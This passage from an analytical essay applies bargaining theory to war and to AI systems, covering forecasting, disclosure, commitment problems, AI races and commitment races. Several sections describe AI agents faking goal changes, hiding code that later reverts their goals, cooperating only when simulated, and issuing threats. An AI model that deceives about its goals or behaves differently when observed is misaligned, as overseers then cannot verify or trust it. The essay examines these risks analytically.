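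Even with good records, it can be hard to tell whether leaders misjudged their chances in a war because they reasoned poorly or because they lacked information the other side kept private. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Fearon attributes much of this gap to private information, because Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. But some Russians also held the Japanese army in contempt, and a less prejudiced analyst might have made a better guess from the same facts. There is no obvious way to tell how much of the gap each cause explains, or whether closing part of it would have prevented the war.

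A list of wars also omits the crises that ended peacefully. Governments in some of those crises may have been just as overconfident, and without those cases a researcher can't tell how much overconfidence raises the risk of war.

### How well can AI forecast a crisis?

AI systems now forecast public events about as well as very good human forecasters. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20.03 points per question. Their lead fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points that summer, far too small to show that either team was better, though four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

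The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports a similar result against superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy. The institute last collected their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes that AI has caught up. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, says it hasn't seen models equal them in a small sample of its client work. It also argues that a model that relies on market prices will repeat the market's overreactions to news.

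Typical questions in the spring tournament were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by a certain date. A forecaster's estimate has little effect on either, but in a war, an enemy that learns of a forecast can change its plans. If an attacker can cross either of two mountain passes and chooses at random, even a perfect forecaster will guess the right one only half the time.

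Uncertainty about where an attack would come doesn't have to rule out a deal, because both sides could still agree on the chance that it would succeed. For avoiding war, agreeing on the odds matters more than correctly predicting each move.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tested models on the war with Iran as it unfolded in early 2026. For each of 11 moments in the crisis, they gave the models only news published beforehand, so the models couldn't have learned the answers in training. The models reasoned better about economics and logistics than about political signals and situations with many actors.

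On the day before the American and Israeli strikes, for example, all the models predicted that military action was close. But when the researchers asked whether Washington might put sanctions or diplomacy first, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash also gave considerable weight to reports of progress in the Geneva talks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated this much less likely, on the grounds that the military build-up was so large that backing down would damage American credibility. Later, Gemini overestimated the chance that Britain would join the war, apparently because opposition politicians were loudly calling for it. A government could try to create signals like these to mislead such a forecaster.

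The study was mainly a close reading of the models' arguments, and stronger models have since appeared. It also tested how well models predicted a conflict as observers, with no enemy responding to them. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) puts models against an opponent in simulated nuclear crises. Before choosing a move, each model predicts the opponent's next move, estimates the risk that it has misread the opponent, and judges how well the opponent can predict the model's moves. But skill at predicting an opponent in a simulation may not carry over to a real government with secrets and internal disputes.

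General knowledge alone may not be enough to forecast conflict. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model from 2024, on 120 cases in Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland. GPT-4o predicted no escalations, but five occurred, including the one in Israel in October 2023. A simple statistical model predicted all five from eleven numbers about recent events, without the country's name. Its reported accuracy score implies that it also raised about 17 false alarms. In a crisis, a false alarm could be dangerous if it led a government to mobilise and its rival to respond.

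### When a better forecast is a reason to fight

Better information can also start a war, especially if only one side has it. Fey and Ramsay studied disputes in which the only alternative to war was a fixed settlement, such as the existing borders. Two optimistic countries may stay at peace because of what each infers about the other's information. But Fey and Ramsay proved that giving one of them full information can make war certain. The better-informed country can't use what it knows to bargain for more, because the settlement is fixed. If the two could renegotiate and both had full information, they could find a deal within the bargaining range.

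Forecasts about the more distant future could also cause wars. A country that expects its rival to overtake it may prefer to attack now, unless the rival can credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. For example, if French and British leaders had foreseen in 1936 how strong Germany would be by 1940, they would have had a reason to fight when German troops entered the Rhineland.

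## Can capable agents reveal what they have reason to hide?

In Slantchev and Tarar's example, A reasoned well but still ran a risk of war, because only B knew how strong B was. A can run a similar risk when only B knows how much war would harm B. B could remove the risk by revealing what it knows, but it may do better by keeping that secret.

### A risk worth taking

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and both know that each has an even chance of winning a war. War would cost A 10. It would cost B only 5 if B is tough but 35 if B is weak, and only B knows which it is. Fighting is therefore worth 40 to A, 45 to a tough B and 15 to a weak B. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

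A tough B will let A have up to 55, and a weak B will let A have up to 85. If A demands 55, it gets 55 for certain. If A demands 85, it gets 85 from a weak B and a war worth 40 from a tough one. When A puts the chance that B is tough at 0.4, the larger demand is worth

0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 40 = 67

on average. A does better by demanding 85, and war follows four times in ten. A demand of 70 would be worse, because a tough B would still fight and a weak B would give up less. This is a risk-return trade-off: a bigger demand brings A more if B gives in but makes war more likely. A should play safe only if it thinks the chance that B is tough is above two-thirds.

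The two sides agree completely about who would win. A knows that any deal giving it between 40 and 55 is in the bargaining range, but it doesn't know whether B would also accept a deal giving A more than 55. Fearon uses this kind of case against Blainey's view that wars begin when countries disagree about their relative strength.

### Why B's word doesn't help

A could ask B whether it is tough. A tough B would say yes, but so would a weak B, because if A believed the answer, it would demand only 55, leaving B with 45 instead of 15. A hears the same answer either way, so it learns nothing and demands 85. Fearon proves that in a general version of this game, announcements with no direct effect on payoffs don't change A's demand, as long as A doesn't pick its demand at random.

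He finds the same problem in the crisis of July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", so the warning had little effect. Meanwhile the German chancellor hid how strongly Germany backed Austria and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, because he didn't want Germany to look like the aggressor. The British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time it was harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

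B can make its claim to be tough more believable by doing something a weak B wouldn't dare to do. Suppose the two sides split the gains from peace equally once A knows the truth, so that A takes 47.5 from a tough B and 62.5 from a weak one. A weak B would gain 15 by passing for tough, while a tough B would gain only 7.5 by avoiding war. Wasting money therefore wouldn't prove that B is tough, since a weak B would be willing to waste more.

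Mobilising the army might work if it created a real chance of war, which a weak B has more reason to fear. With these numbers, a weak B stops bluffing once mobilisation carries more than a 40% risk of war. A tough B would still mobilise, because otherwise A would think it was weak and it would certainly have to fight. Since B is tough four times in ten, the overall risk of war would still be about 16%. Fearon points out that such signals work because they are dangerous, and that they can even raise the risk of war.

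Talk can reveal more under other bargaining rules. Trager (2013), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, finds that when both sides share the benefits of avoiding conflict, a country that demands more can convince its rival that it is more willing to fight, even if making the demand does not itself leave it worse off. Fearon also allows that countries may protect a reputation for keeping their word if they deal with each other often enough.

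### Could a better procedure bring out the truth?

A's single demand is a crude way to negotiate, and more capable parties might design a better one. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that even the best design has limits. They considered a seller with one object and a buyer, each of whom knows only their own valuation. Ideally, the object would be sold whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, both parties would be willing to take part, and nobody outside would have to put in money.

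No procedure can achieve all of this if the buyer's and seller's valuations are independent, each can fall anywhere within a continuous range, and the ranges overlap. Both the buyer and the seller gain by seeming less eager than they are. A procedure has to leave each of them enough profit that they gain nothing by pretending, and those profits add up to more than the trade produces.

Suppose each valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The seller and buyer each write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of their valuation plus 25, and the buyer offers two-thirds of theirs plus 8.3. A seller who values the object at 40 asks for 51.7, and a buyer who values it at 60 offers 48.3. They don't trade, although each would have gained 10 at a price of 50.

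Under these rules, they trade only if the buyer's valuation is at least 25 higher than the seller's. They miss about 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones, so they lose only about 16% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary procedure does better on average in this case. An outsider could make every worthwhile trade possible with a subsidy of 16.7 per negotiation, but that equals the pair's average gain per negotiation from those trades.

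The theorem holds only under certain conditions. If the buyer is certain to value the object more than the seller does, a fixed price between their ranges of possible valuations always works. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (2026) accordingly describes the theorem as applying when the gains from trade are uncertain. A fixed price can also work when only a few valuations are possible. For example, if the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. The proof also assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to each party. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that efficient trade is sometimes possible without that assumption.

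Unlike trade, war always destroys something, so both sides know that some deal would be better than fighting. Either side can also reject a settlement and fight at any point. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), adapted Myerson and Satterthwaite's method to this situation and found that whether any bargaining procedure could guarantee peace depends on what the two sides are hiding.

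If the agents are hiding only what war would cost them, a simple procedure can guarantee peace. In the first example, an arbitrator could propose an even split, which matches the known odds of winning. A prefers 50 to a war worth 40, and B prefers 50 to fighting whether it is tough or weak. But a tough B gets no more than a weak one. Fey and Ramsay prove that if a side's costs could be as low as zero, no procedure that guarantees peace can give that side more for being tough. If toughness earned better terms, a weak B would claim to be tough. A might also refuse to let an arbitrator decide, since its gamble is worth 67 and an even split gives it only 50.

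Peace is harder to guarantee when the sides are hiding their strength. Suppose A and B are fighting over a prize worth 100, and each is equally likely to be strong or weak. Equally matched sides have even odds, and a strong side beats a weak one 80% of the time, so a strong side has a 65% chance of winning on average. If war costs each side 10, a strong side can expect 55 from fighting and won't settle for less. A weak side can always claim to be strong, so a procedure that guaranteed peace would have to give both sides at least 55 on average, whatever their strength. Those shares add up to 110, which is more than the prize is worth.

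Fey and Ramsay prove that no procedure can guarantee peace when war costs this little. If war cost each side at least 15, even a strong side would accept an equal split. An outside power could also close the gap by adding 10 to the prize, as a rich country might do with aid.

These results also apply to mediators and arbitrators who rely on what the parties tell them. To get around the results, a more intelligent mediator would need some way to check the parties' answers, because asking better questions wouldn't be enough.

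### How silence becomes evidence

When claims can be checked, agents can have reason to reveal information even if nobody requires them to. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie about the number but can be vague. If the seller promises "at least six apples", buyers should assume exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. They should assume a box with no label is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number.

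Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts but can't misreport them, and calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". Both arguments assume that proof costs nothing and that the buyer knows when the seller is holding something back.

In the dispute between A and B, a tough B could let A verify that war would cost it only 5. A would then demand 55, and B would accept. If B offered no proof, A would conclude that B was weak and demand 85, which a weak B would accept. Either way, they would avoid war. Good reasoning helps because A has to infer weakness from B's silence, and B has to expect A to do so.

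However, all the gains go to A, whose average payoff rises from 67 to 73. A tough B gets 45 whether it proves its toughness or fights, so it gains nothing by offering proof. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies situations like this, in which the side that learns the truth would use it to leave the other with the least it would accept, and concludes that the effect of giving someone evidence to disclose is then hard to predict. A could promise a tough B better terms in return for proof, but after seeing the proof it would be tempted to demand 55 anyway. If the two sides split the gains from peace, a tough B would gain 7.5 by proving its toughness.

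### When proof isn't available or does harm

B's silence is harder to interpret if a tough B may be unable to prove that it is tough. The table shows the risk of war if a tough B offers proof whenever it can.

| A's initial estimate that B is tough | Proof never possible | Proof possible half the time | Proof always possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 35% | 0% |

In the first row, even unreliable proof makes war less likely. In the second row, A would play safe if proof were impossible. But when a tough B can sometimes offer proof, A takes silence as a sign of weakness and lowers its estimate that B is tough from 0.7 to about 0.54, which is low enough for A to gamble on 85. War then follows whenever B is tough but can't prove it. This is one way that partial improvements in the ability to disclose information could make conflict worse, as Clifton warns.

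A weak B also has reason to oppose inspections. In the second row, it keeps 45 if nobody can prove anything, but only 15 if a tough B can always prove that it is tough.

Genuine evidence can still mislead if B chooses which evidence to show. A film of a successful missile launch is less convincing if A doesn't know how many launches failed. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a persuader who can secretly run extra tests and reveal only the results they like. If the persuader would be tempted to do this, and the audience is unsure enough about how many extra tests were possible, the persuader can't do as well as one who could commit to hiding nothing.

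An agent that proves its strength can also expose a weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country that is vulnerable at one of two sites. Its rival doesn't know which, and would lose more by attacking the wrong site than it would gain by attacking the right one, so it attacks neither. But inspectors measuring the country's army would also discover which site is vulnerable.

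Suppose a raid on that site would cost B 20. If a tough B let the inspectors in, it would get 45 from the settlement and lose 20 in the raid, leaving it with 25. It can get 45 by fighting, so it keeps the inspectors out. Tough and weak Bs now both stay silent, so A can't tell them apart and the risk of war returns. B could avoid this if it could prove how strong its army was without revealing the site, but that may be hard.

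### Disclosure with conditions

B might let the inspectors in if A first bound itself not to use what they learned about the site. In one of Clifton's examples, one side reveals its strength and its secret technology after the other has committed not to exploit the technology. The two sides then settle the dispute with a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning as it would have in a war.

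DiGiovanni and Clifton generalise this idea. Each player hands its decisions to a computer program that can read the other players' programs. The program reveals its owner's secrets and carries out the agreed deal only if the others will do the same. If a player won't, the program punishes that player and reveals nothing to it. They prove that these programs can support every efficient outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could expect if the others punished it. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit no longer applies because the programs verify the facts, so honesty doesn't have to be profitable by itself.

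Two programs that each wait to see what the other will do could wait forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by having each program occasionally cooperate without checking, and otherwise simulate the other program and respond to the result. A cheat can exploit the unchecked cases, but if they occur 1% of the time, cheating gains at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game. The programs also mustn't be able to tell whether they are in a simulation, because a dishonest one could then cooperate in simulations and cheat in the real game.

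The proof assumes that both sides can make binding agreements. It also shows only that a good equilibrium exists, and the players might still disagree about which efficient deal is fair.

### What AI systems could add

Bargaining skill isn't enough to overcome these problems. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a 2017 experiment by Lewis and colleagues in which an agent that had learned to negotiate by trial and error reached agreement with people less often than a model that imitated human negotiators. AI systems might have a bigger advantage in providing proof, because an AI agent, unlike a president, might be able to let a rival inspect a copy of it.

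DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies could read each other's code but not act outside it. The copies would report only what the agents had agreed to reveal, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send anything else. Governments could use an AI inspector in a similar way. It might visit B's bases, report only whether B was tough, and then be erased, so that A never learned about the vulnerable site. This would require B to trust the inspector not to leak anything else and A to trust that its report was honest.

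Cryptography could reduce the need for trust. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) defines a commitment scheme, in which a sender locks in a message that the sender can't change and the receiver can't read until the sender reveals it. B could lock in a list of its bases before talks began, and A could later check that B hadn't altered it. Cryptographers typically assume that secure commitment schemes exist. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined secrets without showing them to one another. Two governments could enter their troop numbers and see only a proposed border.

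But neither method verifies the original information. If B enters a false troop count, the calculation will produce the wrong border without revealing that B lied, so someone still has to count B's troops.

An agent that shows its code also has to prove that it actually runs that code, so code may not be easier to check than an army. Showing the code might also reveal secrets that the agent wanted to disclose only on certain conditions. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the part that makes decisions from the part that stores private information. That may be difficult in a neural network, where an agent's commitments may be spread across a huge number of parameters. Agents from different developers might not understand one another's commitments unless the developers had planned for it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that requiring agents to reveal their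 source code may be impractical and lead to incompatible systems. Clifton adds that determining how willing very complex AI civilisations are to fight might be impossible without computationally intensive simulations.

In 2023, DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and commitment abilities that their solution requires. Agents that could develop these abilities might still delay doing so. Clifton points out that designing a more transparent successor could take a long time, during which an agent might fall dangerously far behind its rivals.

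## What happens when promises cannot be enforced?

Suppose A and B could show each other everything, including their strength, what they would lose in a war and what they planned to do next. They would know which deals they both preferred to war, but they could still end up fighting if one of them would later gain by breaking the deal and nothing could stop it from doing so. A contract solved this problem for Bill and Rose because somebody could enforce it, but governments usually have nobody above them who can do that.

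Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that hidden information alone does not explain some wars well. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and after a few years of fighting each side usually knows the other's strength and resolve quite well. In the 1930s, British leaders kept making concessions because they were unsure how much Hitler wanted, and they became less willing to concede as they learned more. If uncertainty had been the whole problem, learning more should have made a deal easier.

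Powell concedes that this is a judgement about what might have happened. Hitler might have put off attacking Poland in 1939 if he had been sure that Britain would fight. But Germany attacked Britain in the summer of 1940, after British leaders had repeatedly refused to settle.

### A treaty that both sides want

Suppose a declining country and a rising country share income worth 100 this year and 100 next year. A war this year would decide who gets both years' income, and fighting costs each side 10. The declining country would win with probability 0.8 this year but only 0.2 next year. Both countries know this.

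War now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 to the declining country and 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30 to the rising one. To keep the peace, the rising country could give up all of this year's income. But next year it could get 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 by fighting, so it won't accept less than 70 then, whatever it promises now. The declining country can therefore count on at most 100 this year and 30 next year.

| | Declining country gets | Rising country gets |
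|---|---|---|
| War now | 150 | 30 |
| Most generous peace without enforcement | 130 | 70 |
| Binding treaty | 155 | 45 |

The declining country attacks because 150 is more than 130. Both countries would prefer a treaty that gave the declining country 100 this year and 55 next year, and the rising country might even sign it sincerely. But next year the rising country would get 45 by keeping the treaty and 70 by fighting, and the declining country can foresee this. A war that a country starts because it expects to be weaker later is called a preventive war.

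Powell gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Let M be what a side can secure by fighting, B the total value at stake and δ the weight the parties put on the next period compared with this one. For a rising side R and a declining side D, bargaining fails when

δM_R(next) − M_R(now) > B − [M_R(now) + M_D(now)]

The left side is the growth in the rising country's power, and the right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two countries save by not fighting. If next year's income counts as much as this year's, the rising country's power grows by 70 − 30 = 40, while the surplus is only 200 − (30 + 150) = 20. If the rising country's chance of winning next year were 0.6 or less, the growth would not exceed the surplus and the two countries could stay at peace.

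The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size, because a side that weakens slowly has more time to collect concessions while it can still threaten war.

### Hesitation and high ground

Power can also shift because one side hesitates. Suppose two equally strong countries dispute a prize worth 100, war costs each of them 10, and whoever attacks first wins 70% of the time. Attacking first is worth 60 to either country, so each would need at least 60 to hold back, but there is only 100 to divide. If each is equally likely to attack first, war is worth only 40 to each on average, so both would prefer an even split that neither could break. Wars that begin because of the advantage of striking first are called pre-emptive. With these costs, an even split is safe only if the country that attacks first wins no more than 60% of the time.

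Countries also bargain over things that are themselves sources of power, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938 or the Golan Heights in 1967. A country that gives up such a place will be weaker in the next negotiation, but Fearon showed in 1996 that it may still prefer conceding to fighting. If each concession shifts power only slightly, its rival can keep taking small pieces without quite provoking it to fight.

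War becomes more likely when a slice of the disputed territory contains something like a mountain pass, which suddenly improves its owner's chances of winning. How big the jump has to be to cause a war depends on which side makes the offers. Powell finds that any jump can be enough if the side that wants more makes the offers and both sides care a great deal about the future. If the other side makes the offers and a war would destroy a fifth of what they are disputing, the jump has to be at least 25 percentage points.

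Powell argues that disputes over indivisible things are commitment problems too. Two equally strong countries could toss a coin for a holy site worth 100 and expect 50 each, compared with 40 from a war. But the loser would have nothing and could still expect 40 by fighting. Both countries would prefer the coin toss to a war, but they have no way to hold the loser to the result.

Something similar can happen inside a country. A faction in power may prefer war to a good settlement if winning would help it stay in office. The rival faction would gain by buying it off, but can't bind itself to keep sharing the proceeds once it takes over.

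In Powell's last case, war can break out without any shift in power. Two countries at peace may each have to spend heavily on arms every year to deter the other. If both are patient, at least one will prefer war once arms take up a larger share of their combined resources than a war would destroy. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wrote that his government might then have to consider whether it had a duty to start the war at the best moment.

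### Shifting power in the laboratory

These explanations are hard to test on real wars, where private information is always present and nobody can remove a commitment problem to see what happens. Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, tested them in the laboratory. People played repeated rounds of a crisis bargaining game for money, with power about to shift between them. Quek varied whether a player could go back on an offer and whether players had private information.

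In one experiment, conflict was much more common when players couldn't rely on each other's offers. Private information made no significant difference, though the experiment may have been too small to detect one. Power was shifting whether or not players had private information, so the result doesn't show that private information is harmless when power is stable.

In *Rationalist Causes of War* (2013), Quek also compared remedies. Enforcement reduced conflict whether it came from outside, arose within the game or was an unintended side effect. Costly signals, which are supposed to help with private information, had mixed effects. Quek found signs of the commitment problem in historical cases too, including Japan's decision to go to war with the United States in 1941.

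These experiments show that ordinary people notice when a promise is unreliable and will fight because of it, even in a game that lasts only a few minutes. But players who were betrayed lost only a few dollars, and a government that expects to lose its independence may behave differently.

### Could capable agents bind themselves?

Better forecasting wouldn't stop the declining country from attacking, because it attacks on the basis of a correct forecast. Greater capability would be more useful to the rising country, which would get 45 under the treaty but 30 from a war now, and so would gain by making its promise believable. To do that, it needs to face a penalty for breaking the treaty of more than 25, the difference between the 70 it could win next year and the 45 it agreed to accept.

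Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an AI agent could make its promises credible by rewriting its utility function, the rule that ranks outcomes by how much the agent values them. If breaking a promise counted as a heavy loss, the agent would want to keep its promises even when no one could enforce them, and others could make agreements with it on that basis.

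An agent usually has reason to protect its goals, since a future self with different goals will do less to achieve the present ones. Miller and his co-authors argue that an agent should nevertheless change its goals when doing so leads others to treat it so much better that its original goals benefit overall. This only works if the agent cares how others treat it and they can see at least part of its utility function. An agent that quickly became the most powerful in its surroundings would have little reason to make such a change. An agent gaining power would therefore have to make the change while it still needed something from the others.

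An agent would do better still if it could convince others that it had changed its goals when it hadn't. It might even change them sincerely but hide a program that later changed them back. The new version of the agent wouldn't want that, and would have to use resources to search its own code for such programs. Others would worry about them too, so the change would do less to win their trust. The ability to change goals could also make an agent's reputation less reassuring. An agent that broke a promise could rewrite its goals afterwards and become trustworthy again, so it would lose less by cheating.

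Allies could go further and adopt part of each other's goals. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent that wants only paperclips and another that wants only thumbtacks, who agree to value both equally. They then meet a stronger agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their new shared standard, the extra thumbtacks from peace might be worth losing every paperclip. The paperclip agent would then have agreed to both changes and ended up working against its original goal. It could have protected itself by refusing in advance any later change that would set back its original goal, as long as its partner accepted that condition.

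Two agents could also build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, which Clifton calls a "value handshake". If the declining and rising countries were AI agents, they could hand control of both years' income to a system that would pay out 155 and 45. The rising agent couldn't break the deal next year because it would no longer control the income. But both agents would have to understand what they had built, and neither could keep enough power to overthrow it.

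Nobody has tested these ideas on agents with real power over one another. The ideas also depend on the kind of inspection that DiGiovanni and Clifton described, so they face the same difficulties.

### Would a race for advanced AI lead to war?

Progress in AI could itself cause a large and rapid shift in power. Some researchers think that the first country with AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way in every area and keep that position indefinitely. It might promise not to use this advantage against other countries, but once it had the advantage, those countries could do little to punish it for breaking its promise. A rival that expected this might attack first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing on the grounds that, if superintelligence would bring a decisive military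 advantage and states put survival first, the reasons to race also give rivals reason to fight.

The argument depends heavily on how destructive war would be, now and later. In the table, the declining and rising countries are the same as before, but war is more destructive, as it would be between nuclear powers.

| Case | War now is worth to the declining country | Peace is worth to it at most |
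|---|---|---|
| War costs each side 10 | 150 | 130 |
| War costs each side 30 | 130 | 150 |
| War costs each side 30 now, but next year the rising country could win for certain at no cost | 130 | 100 |

When war would do 30 units of harm to each side, the declining country prefers peace even though its chance of winning will still fall from 0.8 to 0.2. It prefers war again if the rising country will soon be able to fight without suffering any harm. For nuclear powers, the choice between war and peace therefore depends heavily on whether AI could protect a country from nuclear retaliation.

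In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon doubts that advanced AI would enable a country to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in one blow. He points out that a huge number of things would have to go right the first time, with no way to test the plan. A threatened country could disconnect its command systems from outside networks or use decoys. If missile defences became too good, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities. A country without advanced AI would still be dangerous to invade if it could destroy even a few cities, so Fearon sees no case for a pre-emptive attack or an intensive arms race. He allows that countries might build new weapons to protect their deterrents, which would bring its own risks.

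These arguments are about capabilities that nobody has seen, and Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. His case is strongest against the idea that being first would by itself make a country safe from retaliation.

Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that a government could still attack because it wrongly believed its deterrent was about to fail. Two other contributors disagree about whether faster progress would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which rivals have to guess what each other's AI can do, so a quick and open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed makes governments and companies cut corners on safety. Powell's condition is another reason for caution about speed, because a fast shift in power can cause war even when nobody has to guess.

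China's leaders would have to believe in the threat before they acted on it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, predicts that China will follow American progress closely, partly through espionage. It also says that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that large language models will lead to superintelligence, although that could change.

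*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) considers three ways such a war could begin and judges the overall probability to be low. Burdette and Demelash think a country would be more likely to attack to keep its monopoly on advanced AI than to stop a rival from getting one. That would fit the example above, since a country with a monopoly is strong now and expects to lose its lead.

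In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure rivals that it wouldn't use such an advantage to threaten their survival. Public promises would put its reputation at stake, but a government that no longer needed anyone's cooperation might care little about its reputation. An aggressive government could also act restrained until it had the advantage. And even if rivals trusted the present government, its members might be replaced, or power might change what they wanted.

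Patell and Guest think a credible promise would be very hard to make if rivals were sure the United States was about to gain overwhelming power. In practice, rivals might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States would get it, or that it would use it against them. A rival that gave each of these a 50% chance, given the ones before it, would put its chance of being dominated at one in eight. Suppose the declining country thinks there is a one in eight chance that the last row of the table applies, and that otherwise the second row does. Peace is then worth up to about 144 to it, and war only 130. It would attack only if it put the chance of domination above 40%, so a promise wouldn't have to be completely believable to prevent a war.

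The United States could also give up some of its ability to dominate others, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Rivals wouldn't have to trust its future leaders, but they would have to be able to check that the ability was gone. Many methods that might achieve this depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

Other proposals rely less on promises. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have suggested that great powers deter one another from seizing control through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to relying on threats of preventive war and recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, including ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled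 weapons. A country that could withstand the actions of a rival that had grown stronger would have less reason to attack it preventively.

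## Can the power to commit cause conflict?

A binding treaty would have kept the declining and rising countries at peace. But an agent that can bind itself to a treaty can also bind itself to a demand, and two agents may commit to incompatible demands. Clifton argues that better ways to commit or share information can't fully solve this problem, because agents will sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to.

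### Two drivers with no steering wheels

In this version of Chicken, a crash is worse than in the earlier one:

| | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Dare | 5, 1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose a driver thinks the other will yield with probability q. Daring is worth 5q − 10(1 − q) on average and yielding is worth 3q + (1 − q), so daring is better if q is above 11/13, or about 85%. If each driver is 90% sure the other will yield, both will dare and they will crash. Each made the best choice given what they believed, and neither was hiding anything about their car or their willingness to risk a crash.

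Drivers who can still steer might yield at the last moment. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can't, so if the other driver sees it in time, their best reply is to yield, and the first driver gets 5. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), gives an example with AI systems. Two AIs can each build a successor that will always demand 60% of some resource, but each needs time to check what the other has built. Both might lock in the demand before either sees the other's commitment. Faster checking would shorten the period in which this could happen, but it would also make a commitment more useful as a threat, because the other side would learn of it sooner. CLR's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*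 makes a similar point about AIs that can read each other's code. This transparency could make aggressive commitments more believable and so more attractive, although it could do the same for cooperative ones.

### The race to commit first

If the first agent to commit wins, every agent has a reason to commit quickly. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents that choose purely by expected consequences as both bullies and cowards. They make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to threats they believe.

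An agent that works out what another will commit to, and adapts to it, has in effect moved second, even if it acts before the other does. Learning about a rival can therefore be a disadvantage, so each agent has a reason to commit before it has thought very much. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which both players would gain by waiting but each is tempted to take the larger share early.

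Hasty commitments might do no harm until much later. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying slightly differently. When they meet many years later, each sees the other's ordinary demands as bullying, and their commitments force them into all-out war.

One objection is that any capable agent would see this coming. Kokotajlo replies that the agents would commit early, when they were less wise than they would later be. Another objection is that people seldom carry out devastating threats. But people can't bind themselves for life just by deciding to, whereas an AI might be able to by changing its code, and a very powerful AI might care less about its reputation. Kokotajlo called these "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held", and they remain an argument about agents that can commit much more firmly than people can.

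*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent agent could avoid the pressure to commit first by not modelling its rivals until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and fell back on the narrower claim that a small overlap between two commitments needn't become a disaster. Not modelling rivals does protect an agent from being bullied into submission. But if both sides do this, they can lock themselves into conflicting commitments, like two drivers in a game of chicken who throw out their steering wheels at the same time.

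### Two ideas of a fair deal

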